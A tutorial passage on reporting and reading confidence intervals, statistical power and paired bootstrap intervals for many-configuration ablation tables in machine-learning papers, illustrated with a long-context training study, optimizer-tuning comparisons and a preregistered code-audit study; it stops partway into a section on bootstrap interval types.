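# Confidence intervals and ablation grids in machine-learning papers: how to report and read many-configuration tables

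## What an ablation grid is and the statistics needed to read one

An ablation is an experiment that removes or changes one part of a method to see what that part contributes. Neuroscientists have long used a similar approach, learning what a brain region does from what fails once it is gone. In *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025) report that Newell introduced the term for technical systems. They write that machine-learning authors now use it loosely, for tuning a setting, swapping one component for another, and often justifying a design after the fact. Abramovich and Chechik (2025), in *AblationBench*, collected 230 ablations from 83 conference papers and found that 41% removed a component and 59% modified one. Between 2023 and 2025, nearly half of all submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, received at least one review that mentioned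 ablations.

One ablation on one model produces a single difference in score, which doesn't show whether a larger model would respond the same way. Authors therefore repeat the comparison across model sizes, context lengths (how much text the model reads at once) and tasks, since any one benchmark has its quirks. The resulting table is an ablation grid. Each cell holds the score of one variant in one setting, and one variant serves as the baseline for the others.

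### The EXACT grid

*Where Does Long-Context Supervision Actually Go?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a grid worth reading closely, partly because it gives an interval for every gain, which most papers don't do.

A language model learns by predicting each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. To fill a long training window, engineers pack many documents end to end and mask the boundaries so that each prediction uses only its own document. A token near the start of a document therefore has little usable context, however long the window. In the 16,000-token (16K) stream that Zhu and colleagues measured, 72.6% of the training signal fell on tokens with less than 4K of usable context. Their method, EXACT, keeps the data the same and raises the weight of long-context tokens in the training loss to 1.15 on average, with rarer context lengths weighted more. This increases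 the share of the signal at 4K and beyond from 27.4% to 30.3%. Setting the extra weight to zero gives ordinary training, so comparing EXACT with standard continued pretraining (CPT, further training of an existing model on new text) is an ablation of the weighting.

The grid covers seven models: Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, LLaMA-3.2 with 1 and 3 billion, and LLaMA-3.1 with 8 billion. Each takes two benchmarks. NoLiMa asks for a fact buried in a long text when the question and the fact share no telltale words, and RULER consists of 11 synthetic retrieval and tracking tasks. Each benchmark appears at "trained" lengths, up to the size of the training window, and at "extrapolated" lengths beyond it. Seven models, two benchmarks and two ranges make 28 comparisons, one to a row. Four of them, in percent:

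| Model (training window) | Benchmark and lengths | Standard CPT | EXACT | Gain | Paired 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B (4K) | RULER trained, 1K–4K | 46.79 | 57.47 | +10.69 | +9.12 to +12.04 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (16K) | NoLiMa trained, 0.5K–16K | 26.38 | 27.29 | +0.91 | −0.02 to +1.76 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B (8K) | RULER extrapolated, 12K–32K | 53.87 | 69.98 | +16.11 | +14.23 to +17.84 |
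| LLaMA-3.1-8B (16K) | NoLiMa extrapolated, 24K–64K | 14.29 | 20.83 | +6.54 | +4.97 to +7.91 |

The paper reports the intervals in an appendix. The main table has only the scores, the gain and an upward arrow. Each score is an average over several context lengths and tasks.

The two variants in each row share the starting checkpoint, data stream, token budget, later fine-tuning and evaluation, so the loss weights are the only intended difference between them. Comparisons between rows are less controlled, because the models with 4K, 8K and 16K windows also trained on three different mixtures of text. Model size, window length and data mixture could each explain why the NoLiMa gain at trained lengths drops from +10.09 on the smallest Qwen to +0.91 on the largest, and the grid cannot separate their effects.

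A smaller table reports ablations of the method itself, on LLaMA-3.1-8B only. On NoLiMa at trained lengths, spreading the same amount of extra weight at random lowered the score by 0.41 points relative to standard CPT. Weighting tokens by their position in the packed window raised it by 1.34 points, and uniformly boosting all long-context tokens raised it by 4.38. The full method raised it by 5.73, and a version with a differently normalized loss came within 0.12 points of that.

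### The statistical terms

Suppose a model answers 240 of 400 questions correctly, or 60%. The 400 questions matter mostly as a sample from a population, which is all the questions of that kind that someone could have written. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) bases its treatment of language-model tests on this view. If the model would get 62% of the population right, then 60% on this sample is unsurprising, and another 400 questions might have produced 64%.

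A confidence interval can sensibly target performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark or on the wider set of similar questions. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, calls the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy". Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider, and two models can differ clearly on the benchmark even when it is unclear from the data which is better in general. Anyone who reports an interval has chosen one of these targets, often without noticing.

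The standard error is the typical size of the random error in an estimate. For questions marked right or wrong, it is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of questions. For a score of 60% on 400 questions, it is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400), or about 2.4 percentage points. Four times as many questions would halve the standard error.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, in this case from 55.2% to 64.8%. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that across many valid studies, 95% of such intervals would contain the true value. Any particular interval either contains it or does not, so the 95% is not the probability that the true score lies between 55.2% and 64.8%. It is also not the probability that a repeat experiment's estimate will fall inside the interval. For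 a repeat of the same size, that probability is about 83%, because the repeat has random error of its own.

The distinction is useful in a grid because, on average, 1.4 of 28 valid 95% intervals will miss their true values, and nothing on the page marks which ones. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, calls the distinction pedantic and largely irrelevant to practical decisions, and he is probably right for one interval on a large benchmark.

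A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, assuming that the hypothesis being tested (usually that two variants do not differ at all) and every other assumption in the calculation are true. In an example from Greenland and colleagues, a measured gain of 3 points has a p-value of 0.13 if the standard error is 2, and 0.003 if it is 1. Neither number is the probability that the method has no effect, because the calculation assumes that it has none.

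Authors conventionally call a result "significant" when p is at most 0.05, which corresponds roughly to a 95% interval that excludes zero. In the EXACT grid, Qwen2.5-7B's gain on NoLiMa narrowly misses this threshold at trained lengths (−0.02 to +1.76) and narrowly meets it at extrapolated lengths (+0.03 to +2.49). It would be odd to treat these as two different kinds of finding.

A false positive occurs when a test finds a difference that doesn't exist. If a lab uses a 0.05 threshold to test 100 tweaks that have no effect, about five will show a significant difference. A false negative occurs when a test misses a real difference, and power is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. Miller estimates that, under plausible assumptions about how scores vary, a benchmark needs about 969 independent questions to detect a true 3-point difference between two models 80% of the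 time, which leaves a 20% chance of a false negative.

Power also matters when reading a grid in which only some results are significant. Greenland and colleagues point out that when two studies each have 80% power and the effect is real in both, one will be significant and the other not about 32% of the time. A method that reaches significance on one model but not on the next may therefore have the same effect on both.

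The ± sign can stand for the standard deviation, the standard error of the mean, or the half-width of a 95% confidence interval. Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, uses blood-sugar readings from 36 people with a mean of 106. The standard deviation, which describes how much individuals differ, is 30. The standard error of the mean is 30/√36 = 5, and the 95% interval runs from 96 to 116. An author could correctly report the same data as 106 ± 30, 106 ± 5 or 106 ± 10.

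Arawjo finds that when AI companies draw error bars at all, they mostly draw one standard error and often don't label it. Such a bar covers the true value only about 68% of the time, and a 95% interval is about twice as wide. Coverage is lower with very few runs. According to *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* (2014), the mean plus or minus one standard error is only a 58% interval when n is 3, as in any table that averages three seeds.

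### What a printed ± covers

The result in any cell could have changed with different test questions, different sampled answers, or a different training run.

The choice of questions and the randomness in a model's answers can contribute very different shares of a score's variance. NIST gives the example of two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, on each of which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on any one question and varied more between questions, while the pattern reversed on judging whether logical arguments are valid. One of Miller's worked cases assumes right-or-wrong scoring and question difficulty spread evenly from impossible to trivial. If the model answers each question once, two thirds of the score's variance then comes from randomness in the answers.

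The training run is the easiest of the three to forget, because a table of scores doesn't show it. Training the same recipe with another seed produces a different model with a different score, and only repeated training can show how much the scores vary. Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, distinguishes comparing predictors (finished models) from comparing learning algorithms (the recipes that produce them). Most method papers make claims about recipes but measure finished models.

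The intervals in EXACT come from a paired bootstrap, which resamples the test questions many times and recomputes the gain each time, so they cover the choice of questions. The models answer by greedy decoding, always taking the most likely next token, which leaves essentially no answer sampling to cover. (Miller advises against reducing randomness merely to steady the scores, because that changes the behaviour being tested and can make questions differ more from one another.) Zhu and colleagues don't report how many training seeds they used, and resampling questions can't show what a second training run would have scored. The interval of +9.12 to +12.04 for the smallest Qwen therefore supports a claim about two particular trained models. The gain may well hold for the training recipe too, since the choice of seed seems unlikely to explain 10 points. The +0.91 gain on Qwen2.5-7B could much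 more easily be due to the seed.

Even with the sources of variation fixed, the width of an interval depends on the exact procedure used to compute it. The paper gives two intervals for the same +6.54 gain on LLaMA-3.1-8B, +4.97 to +7.91 in one appendix and +5.42 to +7.46 in another, and doesn't explain the difference.

In its paper checklist, NeurIPS (2026), another large machine-learning conference, asks authors to state which factors of variability their error bars capture, how they calculated the bars, and whether the bars show standard deviations or standard errors. Authors can give this information in one sentence of a caption.

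### The claims authors draw from a grid

Zhu and colleagues' broadest claim is that EXACT improves all 28 comparisons. This is true of the measured scores, but as a claim about real effects it is slightly stronger than their appendix supports. The intervals there reach just below zero for two gains, Qwen2.5-7B on NoLiMa at trained lengths and LLaMA-3.2-1B on RULER at extrapolated lengths. Neither interval suggests that the method hurts, but both are compatible with no gain. It is a separate question what all 28 rows support jointly.

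Authors also claim that a particular part is necessary. Zhu and colleagues conclude from their weighting ablation that effective left context, the usable text before each token, drives the gains. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, random weighting did poorly and the uniform boost did well, which is good evidence for that conclusion. Their narrower claim, that rarer lengths also need extra weight, rests on the increase from +4.38 to +5.73. The paper gives each variant's gain over standard CPT but no interval for the difference between the two variants.

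A claim of no harm is harder to establish than it looks. The paper reports that ordinary question answering is preserved, with an average change of +0.24 points over six benchmarks on three of the seven models. That rise comes entirely from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, where scores rose 1.68 points; the average change over the other five benchmarks is −0.04. These figures have no confidence intervals. A small measured change is reassuring, but a claim of no harm also needs an interval, to show how large a loss is still compatible with the data, and a limit, set in advance, on how large a loss would matter.

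Finally, Zhu and colleagues claim that the gain grows with length, and they call this their main evidence. On the smallest Qwen model, the NoLiMa gain shrinks from 10.09 points at trained lengths to 5.34 at extrapolated ones. Relative to the baselines of 9.04 and 3.62, it grows from about 112% to about 148%. They use relative gains because, they argue, absolute gains depend on how difficult the task is for the baseline. That is defensible, though dividing by a baseline of 3.62% also magnifies any noise in that baseline. The claim is also about the difference between two gains (statisticians call this an interaction), so its uncertainty depends on the uncertainty of both.

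## Setting the claims, the comparisons and the sample size before the runs

A plan for an ablation grid starts from the claims the author hopes to make in the abstract. Each claim needs a particular comparison, and some comparisons need training runs that are too long to start a week before the deadline. Reviewers tend to notice missing comparisons. Abramovich and Chechik examined 50 ICLR submissions whose reviewers had asked for further ablations, and in 41 cases the authors added the requested experiment.

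### Turning each claim into a comparison

An author can compare two trained models on one task, two training methods on one task, or two training methods across tasks. Williams separates these cases by which factors are fixed and which are random. A fixed factor takes exactly the values the author cares about, such as the two methods. A random factor takes a sample of values from a larger set, and the author wants the claim to hold for the whole set. Three possible claims about EXACT show how the random factors accumulate:

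| Claim | Comparison | Random factors |
|---|---|---|
| This EXACT-trained Qwen2.5-7B beats this CPT-trained one on NoLiMa | Two trained models, one task | Questions |
| EXACT weighting trains better models for NoLiMa than standard CPT does | Two training methods, one task | Questions, training runs |
| EXACT weighting improves long-context ability | Two training methods, several tasks | Questions, training runs, tasks |

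The published intervals for EXACT reflect variation only in the questions, so they fit the claim about two trained models. A claim about long-context ability in general would need many tasks, but the paper has only two benchmarks. Authors usually treat model size as a fixed factor, so a result on seven models applies only to those seven.

The author also has to decide which variants to compare. Williams lists the usual options as the winner against all the others, a new method against each rival, or every pair. The choice greatly affects the number of comparisons. The weighting ablation of Zhu and colleagues has six variants and four average scores, so comparing the other variants with standard CPT takes 20 comparisons, and comparing every pair takes 60.

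A comparison with the baseline often doesn't test the claim being made. The claim that rarer context lengths need extra weight depends on comparing EXACT with the uniform boost (EXACT with one exponent set to zero), but the paper gives no confidence interval for that comparison. The omission would have been hard to overlook if the plan had listed "EXACT minus uniform boost, LLaMA-3.1-8B, NoLiMa at trained lengths".

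### Removing parts and adding parts

Most ablation tables either start from the full method and remove one part at a time, or start from the baseline and add one part at a time. Both can mislead when parts interact. Suppose part A gives more weight to long-context tokens and part B adds more long documents to the training data. They do much the same job, and the scores, in percent, come out like this:

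| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 60 | 68 |
| With A | 68 | 69 |

Removing either A or B from the full method lowers the score by 1 point, but removing both lowers it by 9. A reader who sees only the single removals could conclude that neither part matters. Adding one part at a time has the opposite problem, because each part alone raises the score by 8 points and the sum of 16 overstates the full method's gain of 9.

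Parts that work only in combination produce the reverse pattern. If the four scores were 60, 60, 60 and 69, adding either part alone would do nothing, while removing either from the full method would lose all 9 points. A cumulative table, in which each row adds a part to the row above, has the same problem. In the overlapping example, the part added first gets 8 points of credit and the other gets 1.

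The interaction in the overlapping example is 69 − 68 − 68 + 60 = −7 points, and calculating it requires all four cells. Running every combination takes 2ᵏ variants for k parts, so five parts need 32. A smaller design runs the baseline, the full method, each part alone and the full method with each part removed, which is 12 variants for five parts. If a part appears to help when added to the baseline but not when kept in the full method, or the reverse, it is worth running a full 2×2 grid with the part it probably interacts with. An interaction estimate combines the noise of four cells, so it needs more questions or more seeds than a single gain of the same size.

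Ablations that modify a part, the majority in Abramovich and Chechik's collection, also require choosing a replacement. Several replacements are often reasonable, and an author who tries three and reports only the weakest makes the original part look better than it is. Naming the replacement in the plan prevents this.

### Controls that isolate the cause

Removing a part shows that something in it mattered. A control shows what, by matching the full method in everything except the proposed cause.

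EXACT adds weight to long-context tokens without taking any from the rest, so the total weight of the loss also rises. The random-weighting variant tests whether any uneven or heavier weighting would have helped. It lowered scores on all four averages, by 0.18 to 0.73 points, and the intervals exclude zero for the two averages at extrapolated lengths. Another variant weights tokens by position, since those late in the packed window tend to have more context. It gained 0.28 to 1.34 points, far less than EXACT on every average. A version that normalizes the loss by the weights came within 0.16 points of EXACT throughout, so the larger total is not the source of the gain.

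These are good controls, and many papers have none, but all of them were run on one model, LLaMA-3.1-8B. Repeating the random-weighting control on Qwen2.5-0.5B, where the NoLiMa gain at trained lengths is larger and training takes much less compute, would have shown whether the same cause operates at the small end of the grid.

### Tuning every variant equally

Hyperparameters are the settings an author chooses before training, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights). Williams's scheme assumes that someone has already optimized them for each method on validation data, which is kept separate from the training and test data. Otherwise, a gain in the grid can come from the settings rather than the method.

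A recent example involves Muon, an optimizer (the algorithm that turns errors into weight updates). Training usually includes weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) proposes weakening the decay as the learning rate falls. With this change, a model of about 930 million parameters reached the same validation loss in 264,000 steps instead of 374,000, about 30% fewer. Both versions used identical hyperparameters, which seems fair.

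Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, repeated the comparison on much smaller models. At one shared setting, scaled decay was better by 0.035 bits per byte (a measure of prediction error on held-out text), equivalent to a 1.52-fold saving in compute. When Xin tuned the learning rate and the product of learning rate and decay for both methods, the gap shrank to 0.0026 (95% interval 0.0018 to 0.0034) and the saving to 1.03-fold. Around 90% of the original advantage therefore came from the choice of setting.

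At the same nominal setting, scaled decay applies only about 73% as much total decay over a run as constant decay. The shared setting was too strong for both methods, since the best value was 0.27 times that setting for scaled decay and 0.19 times for constant decay. It therefore hurt the constant-decay baseline more.

The remaining advantage looks real, since all four paired seeds favoured scaled decay. It also grew with model size, from about 10% of the untuned gap at 1.9 million active parameters (those in use for any one token) to 21% at 15 million. But the larger sizes had one seed each, and some of their best settings lay outside the range Xin searched. Apte's models were far larger than Xin's, so it is unclear how much of the 30% would remain after tuning at that scale.

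The wider dispute over Muon has followed a similar course. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) re-examined claims that new optimizers speed up language-model training by 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW, the standard choice. Tuning only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast for a model with 100 million parameters. No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and the advantage fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters.

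A follow-up, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), again finds a speedup of about 10% for plain Muon at 1.2 billion parameters, but 20–30% for a newer variant. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) finds that Muon consistently beat AdamW on models of up to 72 billion parameters, and that AdamW performed worse when each update averaged over very large batches of text. These results suggest that Muon's advantage is real and that equal tuning mainly corrected the estimate of its size.

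The plan needs to define "equal". In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) gave Muon and AdamW 23 candidate settings each per task, then trained the selected ones with five paired seeds. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs after the same amount of data, but AdamW was ahead on both language models after the same training time, because Muon's updates took longer to compute in the implementation they tested. With a single randomly chosen candidate, Muon fell short of its best result by 13.7% on average and AdamW by 7.5%; with ten candidates, both shortfalls were below 1%. Akhtar and colleagues also point out that equal numbers of candidates don't guarantee equal coverage of the useful range. To address this, they and Xin extended the search when the best value fell at its edge.

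Tuning once at a small size and reusing the result at larger sizes is risky. Xin extrapolated the best settings from the two smallest sizes to the third and overshot by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5. The resulting loss was 0.0014 for the baseline and 0.0020 for the new method, the same order of magnitude as the gap between the tuned methods under study.

The problem extends beyond optimizers to networks that predict physical systems. In *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset* (2026), an existing baseline tuned separately for each dataset, within 12 hours of compute, beat the published baselines of the same type on 15 of 17 tasks, sometimes by a factor of ten or more.

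All this tuning should use validation data. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), tuning every model on the test set barely changed the rankings but inflated the accuracy estimates. The inflation was smaller than ordinary run-to-run variation in 35 of 40 combinations of architecture and benchmark. This is mildly reassuring about tables in which every row was tuned on the test set, but it doesn't justify tuning only the proposed method that way.

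Zhu and colleagues used one learning rate and one weight decay for all their runs and report no search. Sharing these settings makes the paired comparisons clean, but standard CPT might have done better at another learning rate. The random-weighting control can't settle this, because AdamW largely cancels a change in the overall size of the loss. A 16-point gain would probably remain after a small sweep for both variants, but the 1-point gains on Qwen2.5-7B might not.

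### How many questions a comparison needs

Miller gives a formula for the number of independent questions needed to detect a true difference δ between two models that answer the same questions:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / δ²

The value z₁ is 1.96 for a 5% false-positive rate, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. The term ω² is the variance across questions of the difference between the two models' expected scores. The σ² terms are the variances from randomness in each model's answers, and K is the number of answers each model gives per question.

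In Miller's example, δ is 0.03, ω² is 1/9 and the answers have no randomness. Since (1.96 + 0.84)² is about 7.85, the required sample size is 7.85 × (1/9) / 0.0009, or about 969 questions. However, ω² should be 1/12. Miller assumes two models whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5. Each has a variance of 1/12, so the variance of the difference is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12, which gives 727 questions. A value of 1/9 would require a correlation of one third. Neither sample size is based on a real benchmark, and Miller's advice to aim for at least 1,000 questions remains sensible.

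It may even be optimistic, because the example assumes graded scores without noise, as when an evaluator reads off the probability a model gives to the correct option. If each model instead samples one right-or-wrong answer per question, with σ² = 1/6 as in another of Miller's examples, detecting the same 3-point difference takes nearly 3,900 questions.

Usually the benchmark already exists and n is fixed. Solving for δ gives the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference the comparison would catch with the chosen power:

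δ = (z₁ + z₂) × √((ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / n)

For models that give one fixed answer per question, as with the greedy decoding in EXACT, the variance is easy to estimate. The difference on any question is +1, −1 or 0, so its variance is close to the share of questions on which exactly one of the two variants is right. A short pilot on one cell is enough to measure that share. The minimum detectable effects at 80% power are, in percentage points:

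| Independent questions | Variants differ on 10% | Differ on 20% | Differ on 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6.3 | 8.9 | 10.9 |
| 400 | 4.4 | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| 4,000 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

A cell of 400 questions therefore gives little evidence about a 2-point ablation, and it can also exaggerate the effect. If two variants disagree on 20% of the questions, a measured gain must be at least 4.4 points to reach significance, so a true gain of 2 points can be significant only when it is measured at more than twice its real size. Detecting the 1.35-point step from the uniform boost to full EXACT would take about 4,300 independent questions even if the variants differed on only 10% of them.

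Readers can calculate the minimum detectable effect from any reported 95% interval by multiplying its half-width by 1.43, which is 2.80/1.96. For Qwen2.5-7B on NoLiMa at trained lengths, the interval of −0.02 to +1.76 gives about 1.3 points. If the true gain were the measured 0.91, it would be significant in about half of evaluations of that size.

The formula needs two adjustments for a grid. First, questions that share a passage are not independent, so they carry less information than the same number of independent questions. Miller gives a version of the formula for that case. Second, correcting for many comparisons lowers the significance threshold. The simplest correction divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons, here 28, and doubles the number of questions each comparison needs.

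*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) is a free Python tool for these calculations. Its quick formula treats the two models as independent, which overstates the sample size needed to compare variants that answer the same questions. A simulation option lets the user set how strongly the two models' results are correlated.

### Dividing a fixed budget

More questions, more seeds and more cells reduce different uncertainties. The squared standard error of a gain is roughly τ²/S + ω²/n, where τ is how much the gain varies from one training seed to another, S is the number of seeds and n the number of questions. Suppose that τ is 1 point and that 1,000 questions also contribute 1 point of error. A single seed then gives a standard error of 1.4 points. Four times as many questions bring it to 1.1, and three seeds with the original 1,000 questions bring it to about the same. Doing both gives about 0.8. With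 one seed, no number of questions can bring it below 1 point, so an author who keeps adding test questions is eventually measuring one pair of models very precisely. (How many seeds a variant needs depends on τ, which a later section estimates.)

If a model samples its answers, collecting several answers per question can also lower the minimum detectable effect. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers it from about 13 points to about 7.5. Even unlimited answers would only lower it to 6.6, because there are still only 198 questions.

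Additions to a grid differ as much in the compute they need as in their benefits. A new benchmark or context length needs only another evaluation of existing models, while a new seed or model size needs training. The EXACT grid uses 14 final models, seven for each variant. Training compute grows roughly with parameters times tokens, and each training stage used 500 million tokens. On that estimate, two further seeds for both variants of the three smallest models would have added about 15% to the training compute and given a first measure of τ, though only for small models.

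Xin divided a budget of 81 runs on a single graphics processor by this logic. Xin first used six runs to check that the gain existed at the shared setting, then 39 to search for the best settings at the smallest size, and confirmed the result there with four paired seeds. Xin ran the larger sizes with one seed per setting and used the variation at the smallest size as a guide to their noise. Xin cancelled a fourth size, where one run would have taken about 390 hours, compared with 23 at the third.

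Some cells also add more information than others. The EXACT models with longer windows are mostly larger and trained on different text, so an eighth model in the same pattern would not separate the effects of window, size and training text. Training Qwen2.5-1.5B with the 0.5B model's 4K window and data would vary only size, and would be more useful for the grid's claims.

### Writing the plan down

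Before the first run that could influence the decisions, the author can record them in a dated file that others can check. Four entries matter most.

- **Primary comparisons.** These are the one or two on which the main claim stands, each with its models, metric and averaging rule. For EXACT, one could be the average gain over the 14 extrapolated rows, and another the full method against the uniform boost.
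- **Family.** This is the set of comparisons over which the author will control false positives, and it should include comparisons that never reach the paper. When Chandrahas tested the gaps between neighbours on a nine-model leaderboard, the correction covered all 36 pairs.
- **Equivalence margin.** Any claim that a change does no harm needs the largest difference that would count as negligible (how to test against it comes later). Xin set a threshold of 0.002 bits per byte for a gain of practical importance. The tuned gap of 0.0026 exceeded it but the low end of its interval did not, so Xin called the gain consistent but not large.
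- **Stopping rule.** An author who adds seeds until a result turns significant will find more false positives than the stated 5%. The number of seeds, or the condition for adding more, has to come first.

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026), a recent paper with elaborate preregistration, measures how often one language model catches faults in code that another wrote. An AI agent designed and ran the studies under Dong's direction. For nearly every study, the registration fixed the hypotheses, the primary outcome, the budget, the stopping rule and the conditions under which a hypothesis would count as failed before the first model call. The rule for collecting faulty programs, for instance, was to repeat generation until there were at least 100 or three passes had finished. It depended only on whether programs passed their tests, so the auditor's performance could not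 affect when collection stopped.

The main study treated its 16 comparisons as one family, so the significance threshold was 0.05/16, or 0.00313. Two comparisons met it. Five registered hypotheses across the programme failed the criteria set for them. In one, adding a sentence to the auditor's instructions raised the share of programs that passed their tests after revision by 5.4 points, with an interval of −0.9 to +12.1. Dong reports that the hypothesis failed but doesn't claim that the sentence had no effect. This is correct because the registrations set no equivalence margin. They also had no minimum-detectable-effect calculation, so Dong had no advance estimate of which effects the studies could miss.

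Registration also can't fix a flawed design. One primary comparison replaced the auditor with a stronger model, whose catch rate over eight readings was 26.4 points lower. But the new model ran at a setting that made its answers nearly identical each time, so it gained little from repeated readings, and the effects of the model and the setting can't be separated in the data. Dong noticed this only after the runs. A control that varied only the setting would have been easy to add at the planning stage.

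Dong records planned departures from the original plan as numbered amendments that state what was known at the time. The dates matter as much as the contents. The registration for one analysis was written a day after the result existed but claimed to predate it, and Dong withdrew the document and lists the analysis as unregistered.

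## Putting an interval on one cell

Each planned comparison is between two trained models tested on the same questions. An interval for that comparison applies only to those two models and leaves out the variation between training runs.

### Two models and 200 questions

Suppose variants A and B of a model answer the same 200 questions, each marked right or wrong:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
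|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 122 | 18 | 140 |
| A wrong | 8 | 52 | 60 |
| Total | 130 | 70 | 200 |

A scores 70% and B scores 65%, a gain of 5 points. The quickest interval uses only those two accuracies. The standard errors, calculated as √(p(1−p)/n), are 3.24 points for A and 3.37 for B. Squared standard errors add when the estimates are independent, so the standard error of the difference is √(3.24² + 3.37²), or 4.68 points. The 95% interval is 5 ± 9.2, from −4.2 to +14.2, which gives little reason to prefer A.

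That calculation would be right if A and B had answered different sets of 200 questions, since one set might have been easier. But they answered the same set, and both tend to miss the hard questions. It is better to compute a paired difference for each question, A's score minus B's. The difference is +1 on 18 questions, −1 on 8 and 0 on the other 174. Its mean is 0.05 and its variance is (26/200 − 0.05²) × 200/199, or 0.128. The standard error is √(0.128/200), or 2.53 points, and the interval is 5 ± 5.0 points, from just above 0 to just below +10. An unpaired comparison would need about 680 questions to get an interval this narrow.

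A reader can't recover the paired interval from the two accuracies alone, so Miller recommends also printing the correlation r between the two models' scores. The paired standard error is √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r·SE_A·SE_B), and in this example r is 0.71. Where a paper prints no correlation, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) offers a rough substitute based on more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many benchmarks, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one model's score. For A and B, this rule gives 3.2 points instead of 2.5. Scores of variants trained from the same checkpoint will often be more correlated than the rule implies, so for an ablation it should usually give an interval that is too wide.

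The paired interval rests on a normal approximation, but with only 26 disagreements the exact calculation is easy. If A and B were equally good, each disagreement would be a fair coin toss. The chance of 18 or more heads in 26 tosses is 3.8%, and doubling it to cover both directions gives a p-value of 0.076. This is the exact form of McNemar's test. The normal approximation gives 0.048 for the same data, so the interval just excludes zero even though the exact p-value is above the usual 0.05 threshold.

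The two results differ because disagreements come in whole numbers. A split of 18 to 8 gives an exact p-value of 0.076, a split of 19 to 7 gives 0.029, and no split of 26 gives a value in between. The normal approximation replaces these steps with a smooth curve and measures the tail from 18, which cuts off about half of the probability that belongs to 18. Starting the tail at 17.5 raises the approximate p-value to 0.078, close to the exact value. The steps shrink as the counts grow. With four times the data in the same proportions (72 against 32), both methods give a p-value of about 0.0001.

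The exact test is cautious, since with 26 disagreements and a 0.05 threshold it would find a false difference only 2.9% of the time. The approximation is slightly too generous. Under either method, the data are consistent with anything from no gain to a gain of about 10 points, and a claim that holds under only one of the two calculations is too fragile for an abstract. When there are only a few dozen disagreements, it makes sense to print the two counts and the exact p-value next to the interval. Dong similarly gives an exact McNemar test alongside each main paired comparison.

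### The paired bootstrap

The bootstrap replaces the formula with simulation. It treats the questions in the benchmark as a stand-in for the population they came from, draws new samples from them, and records how much the gain varies. For a row that averages several tasks and context lengths, the procedure is:

1. Make one record per question, holding the scores of both variants.
2. For each task at each length, draw as many records as there are questions, with replacement. Some questions will appear twice or more and others not at all.
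3. Compute both variants' scores for each task and length from the drawn records, average them exactly as the table does, and subtract one average from the other.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Sort the resampled gains and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the interval.

Step 2 preserves the pairing. If the code draws one sample for A and a separate one for B, it produces the ±9 interval again, and nothing in the output reveals the mistake.

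Step 3 ensures that the interval describes the number reported in the table. For the EXACT ablations, Zhu and colleagues resample examples within each evaluation cell and, in each replicate, recompute the macro-average, which weights every cell equally. Pooling all the questions would estimate a different quantity. Suppose a row averages two tasks, one with 100 questions and a gain of 10 points and the other with 900 questions and no gain. The macro-average gain is 5 points, but the pooled gain is 1. The macro-average is also less certain than the total of 1,000 questions suggests. If individual questions are equally noisy in both tasks, it is only as precise as a simple average over 360 questions, because the small task makes up half of the average.

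On the 200-question example, the bootstrap gives an interval of about 0 to +10, the same as the formula. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary when the score is a plain mean over many questions, as it is here, and reserves it for complicated sampling schemes or estimators. Wang points out that Efron, who introduced the bootstrap in 1979, and Tibshirani used the standard error of a mean as their example of a problem that doesn't need it.

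Most grids can use a formula instead of the bootstrap. Even for a macro-average, if the cells are independent, the standard error of the gain is the square root of the sum of the cell gains' squared standard errors, divided by the number of cells. An interval from a formula also doesn't depend on a random seed. The bootstrap is practical because the same code works for every column of a table, including columns with no simple formula.

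Several common scores do need it, or are awkward without it. The F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, is often computed once over the whole test set, so there are no per-question values to average. Medians are another example. Relative gains, such as those Zhu and colleagues use for their claims about length, are a third, because both the gain and the baseline it is divided by vary from sample to sample.

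*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tests AI systems that write peer reviews. One score is the share of weak-strong paper pairs in which the weak paper receives more comments. Thirty weak and thirty strong papers make 900 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent because each paper belongs to 30 of them. Nguyen and colleagues therefore resample papers and recompute the score each time.

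### Percentile, basic and BCa intervals

The procedure above produces a percentile interval. Software usually offers two alternatives that use the same resampled gains differently. Suppose the measured gain is +6 and the middle 95% of resampled gains runs from +4 to +9:

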